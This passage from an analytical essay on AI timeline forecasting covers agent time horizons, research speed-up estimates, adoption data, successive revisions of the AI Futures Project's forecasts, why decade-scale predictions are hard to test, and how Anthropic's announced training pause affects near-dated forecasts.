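OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update of the company's data, gives a more favourable picture of longer tasks. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon must therefore have been around two or three hours, roughly ten times Naam's 80% horizon. On METR's benchmark, the 50% horizon is only about five times the 80% horizon.

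The larger ratio suggests that in real research, agents often fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A few persistent obstacles could keep the 80% horizon short even while agents improve quickly at long tasks. That would reconcile OpenAI's figures with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied.

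Success rates at work also depend on what people choose to delegate. Researchers who see agents handle easy requests well may give them harder ones of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also avoid requests they expect agents to fail, which would make agents look better than they are. METR's benchmark avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks.

When a survey asked OpenAI's researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But the company still describes people as central to its research. An assistant can be that valuable without being able to work alone, so these answers are almost as consistent with a distant date as with a near one.

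Naam's data make a near date somewhat less probable, because if the date were near, the best-equipped users in the world would more likely be able to leave agents alone for hours. But a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so its importance depends on how fast agents' reliability at work grows, and the published series covers less than a year.

### Adoption, profits and jobs

Outside the AI companies, many people use AI but few appear to rely on it for most of their work. About a quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

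Profits have changed less than usage. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. None of these surveys separates agents that complete whole tasks from chatbots that answer occasional questions.

The evidence on employment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total headcount had not visibly dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must have caused at least part of the decline.

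Large gains in individual productivity can produce little overall progress. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk, because AI sped up some stages of research more than others.

If each of the 16% of employees who use AI daily saved seven hours of a 40-hour week, the total saving would be 2.8% of all working hours. Spread over three years, that is less than one percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in productivity growth could easily hide.

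Both views predict weak effects of this kind for the first few years. Suppose agents did 2% of cognitive work in 2026. If their share doubled every year, it would pass the working definition's 54% threshold in 2031. If it grew by 15% a year, it would pass it in 2050. Yet in 2027 the shares would be 4% and 2.3%, and if cognitive work is half of all work, the difference would be less than 1% of all work.

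Productivity can lag even further behind, as it did when factories adopted electricity. Flat profits in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a near date, much as wide adoption is weak evidence for one. Profit and adoption figures would be far more informative in 2030, when agents would do 32% of cognitive work on the fast path and 3.5% on the slow one.

### How strongly each observation separates the views

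The Bayes factors in the table are rough judgements, and reasonable people could choose different ones. Multiplying them would exaggerate the evidence, because the same improvements in the same models produced both the time horizon and the freelance results. The rows that favour a far date overlap too, since poor judgement is probably one reason agents are unreliable at work.

| Observation | If the date is near | If the date is far | Approximate Bayes factor |
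|---|---|---|---|
| The time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months | Expected | Likely with slow adoption, unlikely with slow capability | 1.8 in favour of near |
| Anthropic's progress roughly doubles, on largely redacted evidence | Fairly likely | Possible, through spending or catching up | 1.75 in favour of near |
| Google DeepMind reports no significant speed-up | Possible, since companies differ | Expected | 1.3 in favour of far |
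| Success on freelance projects rises from 2.5% to 41.3% | Expected | Likely with slow adoption, unlikely with slow capability | 2 in favour of near |
| Models fall short on tasks that need judgement | Likely, if the gap closes soon | Very likely | 1.3 in favour of far |
| Agents at AI companies are 80% reliable only on tasks of 9 to 16 minutes | Possible, if reliability grows quickly | Likely | 1.5 in favour of far |
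| Effects on profits, jobs and productivity are small or unclear | Expected this early | Expected | About 1 |

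## How are trends turned into dates, and how stable are the results?

An observation about today's AI can make a near date more or less likely, but to get a specific year, most forecasters extend a trend until it reaches a level they associate with the milestone.

### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster picks a quantity that people have measured for some time, such as computing power, the task time horizon or revenue. They estimate how fast it grows and what shape the curve will have, and set the level that counts as the milestone. They also decide how much AI will speed up its own development, which would bend the curve upwards.

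*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) includes a very simple example. The leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If the milestone is $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, revenue has to grow 5,000-fold, which takes six years at that rate and gives a date around the end of 2031.

Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only about 19 months. But if revenue only doubled each year, reaching $100 trillion would take more than 12 years. The forecasters who did the calculation admit that it is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off.

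### Biological anchors

The best-known early forecast of this kind came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how the forecast worked and what went wrong.

Cotra's forecast used effective compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI, adjusted upwards as better algorithms get more out of each calculation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations. Nobody knew how many calculations it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra weighted several guesses from biology, called "biological anchors", including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

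Earlier comparisons with the brain produced very different dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used one to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

Much of Cotra's report has held up well. As she expected, AI improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and she was close on how much they would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%, a threefold improvement each year.

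Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the image-recognition result that Davidson also used, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

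Suppose the milestone needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and that the computing power available for training grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and reaches that level in 18 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows nearly 11-fold a year and gets there in less than 12. An error of this size about algorithms therefore shifts the date by about six years, with every other input unchanged.

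In 2023 Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra, who now works at METR, had moved her own date to 2040 by 2022. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she writes that the software engineering predictions for 2026 she had made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative after about a month.

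### A worked example

Most forecasters now prefer to extrapolate from measurements of what AI can do. Suppose the 80% task time horizon was four hours in March 2026, in line with Naam's figure for early 2026. It would have to double about 5.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 9.0 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

The table multiplies these numbers by a doubling time of four or seven months, the range of recent estimates. The lower two rows allow for the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real research at OpenAI. With that gap, a four-hour benchmark horizon would correspond to about seven minutes of real work, so reaching a given horizon in real work would take five more doublings.

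| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 5.4 | 22 months (January 2028) | 38 months (May 2029) |
| Working year | 9.0 | 36 months (March 2029) | 63 months (June 2031) |
| Working month of real tasks | 10.4 | 42 months (September 2029) | 73 months (April 2032) |
| Working year of real tasks | 14.0 | 56 months (November 2030) | 98 months (May 2034) |

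The doubling time matters most overall, because it multiplies the effect of every other choice. Changing it from four months to seven adds 16 months to the shortest case and 42 to the longest. Naam's correction matters nearly as much, adding 20 or 35 months depending on the doubling time. Raising the threshold from a month to a year adds 14 or 25.

The correction could also be much smaller. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a half or a third of the horizon on METR's tasks, which would add 4 to 11 months. But for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it estimates a 50% horizon about 20 times longer than METR's. Agents would reach a horizon of one working month on those tasks more than a year earlier than on METR's.

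A month and a year are also fairly low thresholds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough to automate coding, or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years. A hundred working years is 15.6 doublings away, which would take 62 months even with the faster doubling time. With a range that wide, the choice of threshold affects the forecast date more than the choice of doubling time. Neither choice gives a date for an agentic phase, though, because employers would still have to hand the work over.

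The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working year in about 24 months instead of 36. It would reach 100 working years eight months later and infinity at 40 months, so the choice of threshold would hardly affect the forecast date.

One argument for an accelerating curve is that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite. But that does not show that the doublings are getting shorter now, and the choice of curve has a large effect on the forecast. When Kokotajlo replaced an accelerating curve with a plain exponential in December 2025, his model's date for automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030.

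Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fit its capability measures well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an early 2026 revision of METR's figures, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had recently scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep expanding it as quickly once it made up a large share of their computing costs.

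### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project published two timeline models alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 and replaced them in December with the AI Futures Model. The new model began with METR's time horizon and a guess about the horizon an AI would need to reach the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, when it could replace a company's programmers. It used these to estimate the effective compute such an AI would require.

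The model then estimates when a leading company will have that much effective compute. Growth slows if the company runs short of chips, money, electricity or researchers, and speeds up if AI takes over some of the research.

After AC, the pace depends mainly on what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from the results. Taste matters even with perfect programmers, because a company's computing power limits how many experiments it can run. SAR arrives when AI matches the best human researcher in taste as well as coding. TED-AI comes later, and the forecasters describe the step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

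The forecasters do not know the right value of most inputs, so they give each one a range and run the model many times, drawing values at random from those ranges. Some of the ranges come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The runs differ in what happens once AI has automated AI research. In the December version, with Lifland's inputs, improvements in taste alone made progress accelerate in 38% of runs. In the median run, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last.

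Forecasters also adjust a model's output for what the model leaves out. Lifland moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had also chosen a later date than one of the April 2025 models, which gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than AC. His own median for that milestone was 2030.

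### Revisions since *AI 2027*

In the scenario, AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. This was the single most likely year in its writers' forecasts, but many readers took it to be the date they expected. A forecaster's median can be later than the most likely year. For example, someone who gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the rest spread over later years, has a median in 2029 even though 2027 is the most likely year. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which exaggerated the change.

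The table gives the medians from successive updates.

| Milestone and forecaster | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC, Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 | – |
| AC, Lifland | 2030 (superhuman coder) | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 | – |
| AC, Halstead | – | – | – | January 2029 | – |
| SAR, Kokotajlo | – | 2031 | – | End of 2028 | 2027 |
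| SAR, Lifland | – | – | – | About 2030 | 2027 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid 2029 | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all forecasters) |
| TED-AI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid 2033 | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all forecasters) |

(In December, Kokotajlo himself gave 2030 for AC, but the April update describes his earlier median as late 2029.)

Both forecasters had already shortened their timelines by decades. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when he thought that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and had moved it to 2032 by the end of 2024.

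The move to later dates in 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the December version put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than one of the April models had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* divides the difference roughly like this:

- Two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before it automates coding. The old model had ignored the fact that further improvements get harder to find, and it also contained a bug.
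- One year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments use, which the old model had left out.
- One year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly those for the time horizon.

In the new data, the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied, but this explains only about 0.6 years of the five.

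Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which gave AGI close to an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Critics read more into the change than that. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 or at any point in Donald Trump's second term, and that even Kokotajlo now thought it would probably not arrive this decade.

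The forecasts began to move back to earlier dates in April 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted METR's revised measurements, added new models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In the worked example, a horizon that starts at four hours and doubles every 5.5 months takes 58 months to reach three working years. The shorter doubling time alone cuts that to 42 months, the lower threshold alone to 49, and both together to 36. The doubling time came from measurements, but a forecaster lowered the threshold because one model impressed him, and nobody can check his new figure until an AC exists.

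### Coding uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were dissatisfied with the time horizon, so in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they added two other ways to estimate when AC would arrive. One uses revenue. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

In the simplest version, the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a fixed rate. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift in August 2026 was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that AC corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the result changes when one of his three inputs is different.

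| Input changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR study | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC at an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters much less here than for the time horizon, which is an advantage. But this approach depends on measurements of uplift, and these disagree badly. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

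Forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence because they chose the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception, but acknowledged that they might still have favoured values that confirmed their views.

They also remained very uncertain. The three forecasters used the same model and largely the same evidence, but their August 80% intervals for AC differed widely in length. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030 (about 3 years), Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050 (about 23 years), and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070 (about 43 years).

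### The November update

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. In August the forecasters had judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but by November they thought AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of that scenario.

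They estimated the date of SAR in several ways, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
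| Use Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The employees' reports could make the date too early if the employees exaggerate. Davidson's model assumes that AI's work on its own software is enough to keep progress accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute.

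The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than agreement between six separate studies would be. Most of the methods depend on data from one company, Anthropic, and the research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If Anthropic's progress was unusually fast for reasons unrelated to automation, most of the estimates would be too early.

For the last row, the forecasters kept the model unchanged but discarded every run in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would have shown a speed-up of 1.7 or more. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the runs that reached 1.7 in November had usually been accelerating faster than that.

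Discarding runs makes sense if the model is right and something unlikely happened, but the model could also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 25% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, their confidence should fall to 59%. Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws that could explain the miss but reached no firm conclusion, so they used the filtered model alongside simpler methods.

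### Updating or overreacting?

Other forecasters also moved their dates. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026). A year earlier, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had substantially lowered the estimated probability of AGI before 2029, because progress in 2025 had been only somewhat faster than usual.

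These changes could be a sign of good forecasting, since a forecaster who never revises a date is ignoring the evidence. Or forecasters may be giving too much weight to recent events, moving their dates later after a disappointing summer and earlier after an impressive autumn.

A rough test can show whether a forecast has moved too much. If a forecaster starts by giving an event probability p and updates correctly, the squares of all their later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, will on average add up to p × (1 − p). For someone who starts at 50%, that is 0.25.

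A hypothetical forecaster's probability of AC before 2028 was 50% in April 2025, 30% in December, 40% the next April, 50% in August and 80% in November. These figures are guessed to roughly fit Kokotajlo's medians. The squared changes so far are 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.15. From 80%, future squared changes are expected to add 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, for a total of 0.31. That is somewhat above the average of 0.25, but one forecast can easily exceed it by that much. Someone who went from 50% to 10%, then 80%, then 20% would already be at 1.01, and we could reasonably suspect them of overreacting.

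A modest change in a forecast can look dramatic when it is reported as a median. If a forecaster assigns two percentage points of probability to each year around the median, moving five points from before the median to well after it delays the median by two and a half years. Lifland's August distribution was spread especially thinly at the late end, with 40 points of probability between January 2030 and October 2070.

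Mowshowitz thinks both problems are present. In his view, forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier, and some are now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* has good evidence for the complaint about delay. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

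Sentinel and the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts in the same direction, which adds only a little support. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which the most influential new evidence was one METR report. Critics also question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on its cooperation.

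The more someone trusts the report, the more it should have changed their forecast. In August, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. SAR is harder, so his chance of SAR by the end of 2027 was perhaps one in eight, or odds of 1:7. Suppose a real doubling of Anthropic's speed by late 2026 was 90% likely if SAR arrives by the end of 2027 and 8% likely if it doesn't. If the doubling is certain, the Bayes factor is about 11, and the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 rises to 62%, close to the view he and his colleagues took.

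But if METR's report is as fallible as assumed earlier (80% likely if the doubling is real, 20% if it is not), the Bayes factor is only 3, and the chance rises to 30%. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence too, so they could reasonably have ended up higher. The move towards earlier dates therefore looks justified, but a forecaster who had seen only the redacted report had good reason not to call SAR in 2027 likely.

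## Why are decade-scale estimates hard to test?

Waiting to see what happens is a weak test of decade-scale estimates. An agentic phase can begin only once, and when forecasters spread their probability over decades, whether it begins in a given year barely helps show which of them were right. This would be true even if everyone had agreed on exact resolution criteria.

### The arithmetic of a single event

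Suppose two forecasters use the working definition. One gives the agentic phase a 2% chance of starting each year, if it has not already started, and the other gives it 5%. If the first year is 2027, their median start years are 2061 and 2040, about two decades apart.

The 2% forecaster gives a year without an agentic phase a probability of 98%, and the 5% forecaster gives it 95%. Each such year therefore favours the 2% forecaster by a Bayes factor of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. After ten years the factor is

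(0.98/0.95)¹⁰ = 0.817/0.599 = 1.4

After 20 years it is 1.9. To find when it reaches 10, we solve (0.98/0.95)ⁿ = 10, which gives

n = ln 10/ln(0.98/0.95) = 2.303/0.0311 = 74 years

An observer who began with equal confidence in both forecasters would be 58% confident in the 2% forecaster after 10 years and 65% confident after 20. The observer would probably not reach 91% within either forecaster's lifetime.

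The arrival of the phase would not settle which forecaster was right either. Suppose it begins in year ten, after nine years without it. The 2% forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.98⁹ × 0.02, or 1.7%, and the 5% forecaster gave it 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or 3.2%. The Bayes factor is 1.9 in favour of the 5% forecaster. It would be highest, at 2.5, if the phase arrived in the first year, while an arrival after year 30 would favour the 2% forecaster.

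Forecasts that differ more are easier to tell apart. In this table, years without arrival favour the lower rate, and arrival in year ten favours the higher one.

| Yearly hazard rates | 10 years without arrival | 20 years without arrival | Years needed for a factor of 10 | Arrival in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 1.1 | 1.2 | Over 220 | 1.4 |
| 2% and 5% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 74 | 1.9 |
| 1% and 10% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 24 | 4.2 |
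| 2% and 20% | 7.6 | 58 | 11 | 1.6 |

Someone who gives the phase a 20% chance of arriving each year expects it within about four years, so a decade without it counts heavily against their estimate. If it arrives in year ten, that does little to support the estimate, because they expected it much sooner.

### Near dates and confident forecasts

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that is much easier to test, giving TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Suppose one forecaster gave 65% and a sceptic gave 5%. If TED-AI has not arrived by the start of 2028, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of 0.95/0.35, or 2.7. If it has arrived, the evidence favours the other forecaster by a factor of 0.65/0.05, or 13. Even the weaker result, after 13 months, would provide as much evidence as 32 years without an agentic phase would in the comparison of 2% with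 5% a year.

A factor of 2.7 is far from a refutation, since anyone who says 65% should expect to miss about a third of the time. The same miss would favour the sceptic by a factor of 19 over someone who had given TED-AI 95%, but by only 1.5 over someone who had given it 35%.

By comparison, the 80% interval that Lifland gave in August for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The event would fall outside that interval only if it arrived in the next six months or did not arrive for almost 44 years, and he gave those outcomes a combined 20% chance. A forecast that broad can still score worse than a narrow one that turns out right. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2030, someone who had put 50% on that year would have given the outcome ten times the probability of someone who had put 5% on it. But almost no single arrival date would show that the broad forecast was bad.

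When the evidence is weak, an honest forecaster has to spread the probability widely. Narrowing the range just to make the forecast testable would be a mistake, so a broad forecast is not necessarily worse for being hard to test.

A near date also doesn't make a forecast testable if nobody knows what would count as a miss. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but it has to work out a precise meaning for "powerful AI" before the prediction can be tested. Its author also wishes Anthropic had predicted some earlier steps.

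### Many questions, one history

Researchers normally get round the problem of single events by checking calibration over many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of 25 independent events. The standard error of the share that happens is

√(0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. If 60% of the events happen, the forecaster may be underconfident or may just have had ordinary luck. It takes 100 questions to bring the standard error down to five points.

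Those figures assume that the outcomes are independent. Questions about AI timelines are not. If the supply of chips collapsed in 2028, forecasts about automated programmers, researchers and accountants would all come out too early together, much as forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated several AI benchmarks at once. When the average correlation between outcomes is r, n questions are worth only about

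n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 25 questions are worth 1.9, and the standard error rises from 10 points to 36. Adding questions hardly helps, because the formula never gives more than 1/r. At that correlation, a thousand questions about AI timelines are worth fewer than two independent ones.

Adding more forecasters doesn't help much either, since they are all waiting for the same event and reading the same news. Besides the AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz lists several people who revised their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. An error in that report could skew all of their forecasts.

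*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly, and that researchers have to track accuracy on intermediate questions instead.

Even good calibration would not prove that a forecaster had much insight. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) points out that a vague forecaster can pass the same calibration test as a truthful and better-informed one. Suppose there are 50 days with a 90% chance of rain and 50 with a 10% chance. One forecaster gives the right figure each day, and another says 50% every day. It rains on about half the days, so both are well calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09 and 0.25. A timeline that spreads its probability almost evenly over a century resembles the forecast of 50% every day. It may be perfectly calibrated but of little use to someone planning for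 the 2030s.

### Late feedback and weak incentives

People who make 20-year forecasts get very little practice. Someone who made one every year from the age of 30 would see the first result at 50. By 65 they would have 16 results, as many as a weather forecaster gets in just over two weeks, and all 16 would come from overlapping parts of the same 35 years.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, nine forecasters rated potential research questions. One question, about how effective long-term AI forecasting can be, averaged 4.10 for importance but 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of any question. The agenda notes that feedback matters to individual forecasters and to anyone choosing between methods. But faster feedback doesn't help all forecasters equally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a project with yearly results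 in which machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

Distant rewards also give forecasters little incentive to report their true beliefs. Suppose a sponsor promises to pay a forecaster $1,000 in 20 years, minus $1,000 times their Brier score. Misreporting a probability by d lowers the expected payment by $1,000 × d². A forecaster who believes 60% but reports 80%, because it makes a better headline, expects to lose $40, which is worth about $15 today at 5% interest. The rule is proper, meaning that honest reporting maximises the expected payment, but a single invitation to speak at a conference would easily outweigh the penalty.

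*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) studies forecasts of when something will happen, and finds that even when forecasters are offered no reward, reputation alone is enough to strongly distort the dates they report. A forecaster who names a near date may get credit for it soon, while one who names a distant date can't be embarrassed for a long time, so reputation could push the reported dates in either direction. Inferring what a forecaster really expects from the date they report requires knowing what they hoped to gain. The paper offers no easy solution, and concludes that any attempt to reward such forecasts risks creating bad incentives.

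### Dates that move before anyone can test them

Most forecasters replace their estimates long before anyone can test them against the outcome. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*.

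Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively plan to update their forecasts every quarter. Over 20 years, that would produce 80 versions to score. Scoring only the last version would be too generous. Suppose someone gives an event 10% for 19 years and 95% in the twentieth, when it happens. Their final forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. But if each forecast is weighted by how long it stood, their average score is 0.77, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% throughout. The early versions are also the ones people would have needed for planning.

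Scoring every version would stop forecasters from being judged only on their latest views, but it wouldn't add much evidence about their skill, because all 80 versions concern the same event.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They don't repeat the condition for TED-AI, but it presumably applies there too, since they expect TED-AI to come after SAR. If such a slowdown happens, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.

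The condition became hard to apply within three weeks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

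*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his standard, the slowdown was deliberate and substantial, so the forecast for 2027 might already be void.

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues in the meantime. Amodei compared the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland looked at how much it changes the date a capability arrives, so they could both be right about their own question.

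Other forms of slowdown matter more. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on further capabilities, and proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates these effects:

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI automates its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
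| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The delay to TED-AI is longer because the wait applies again to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and got similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

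If the near-dated forecast's 65% chance of TED-AI is spread evenly over the 13 months from December 2026 to December 2027, each month accounts for five points. A three-day delay then removes about half a point, and a four-week delay removes nearly five. A 60–90-day delay would remove 18 to 25 points and leave a chance of roughly 40–47%. A forecaster could therefore be right about the technology and still miss the date because of a new law.

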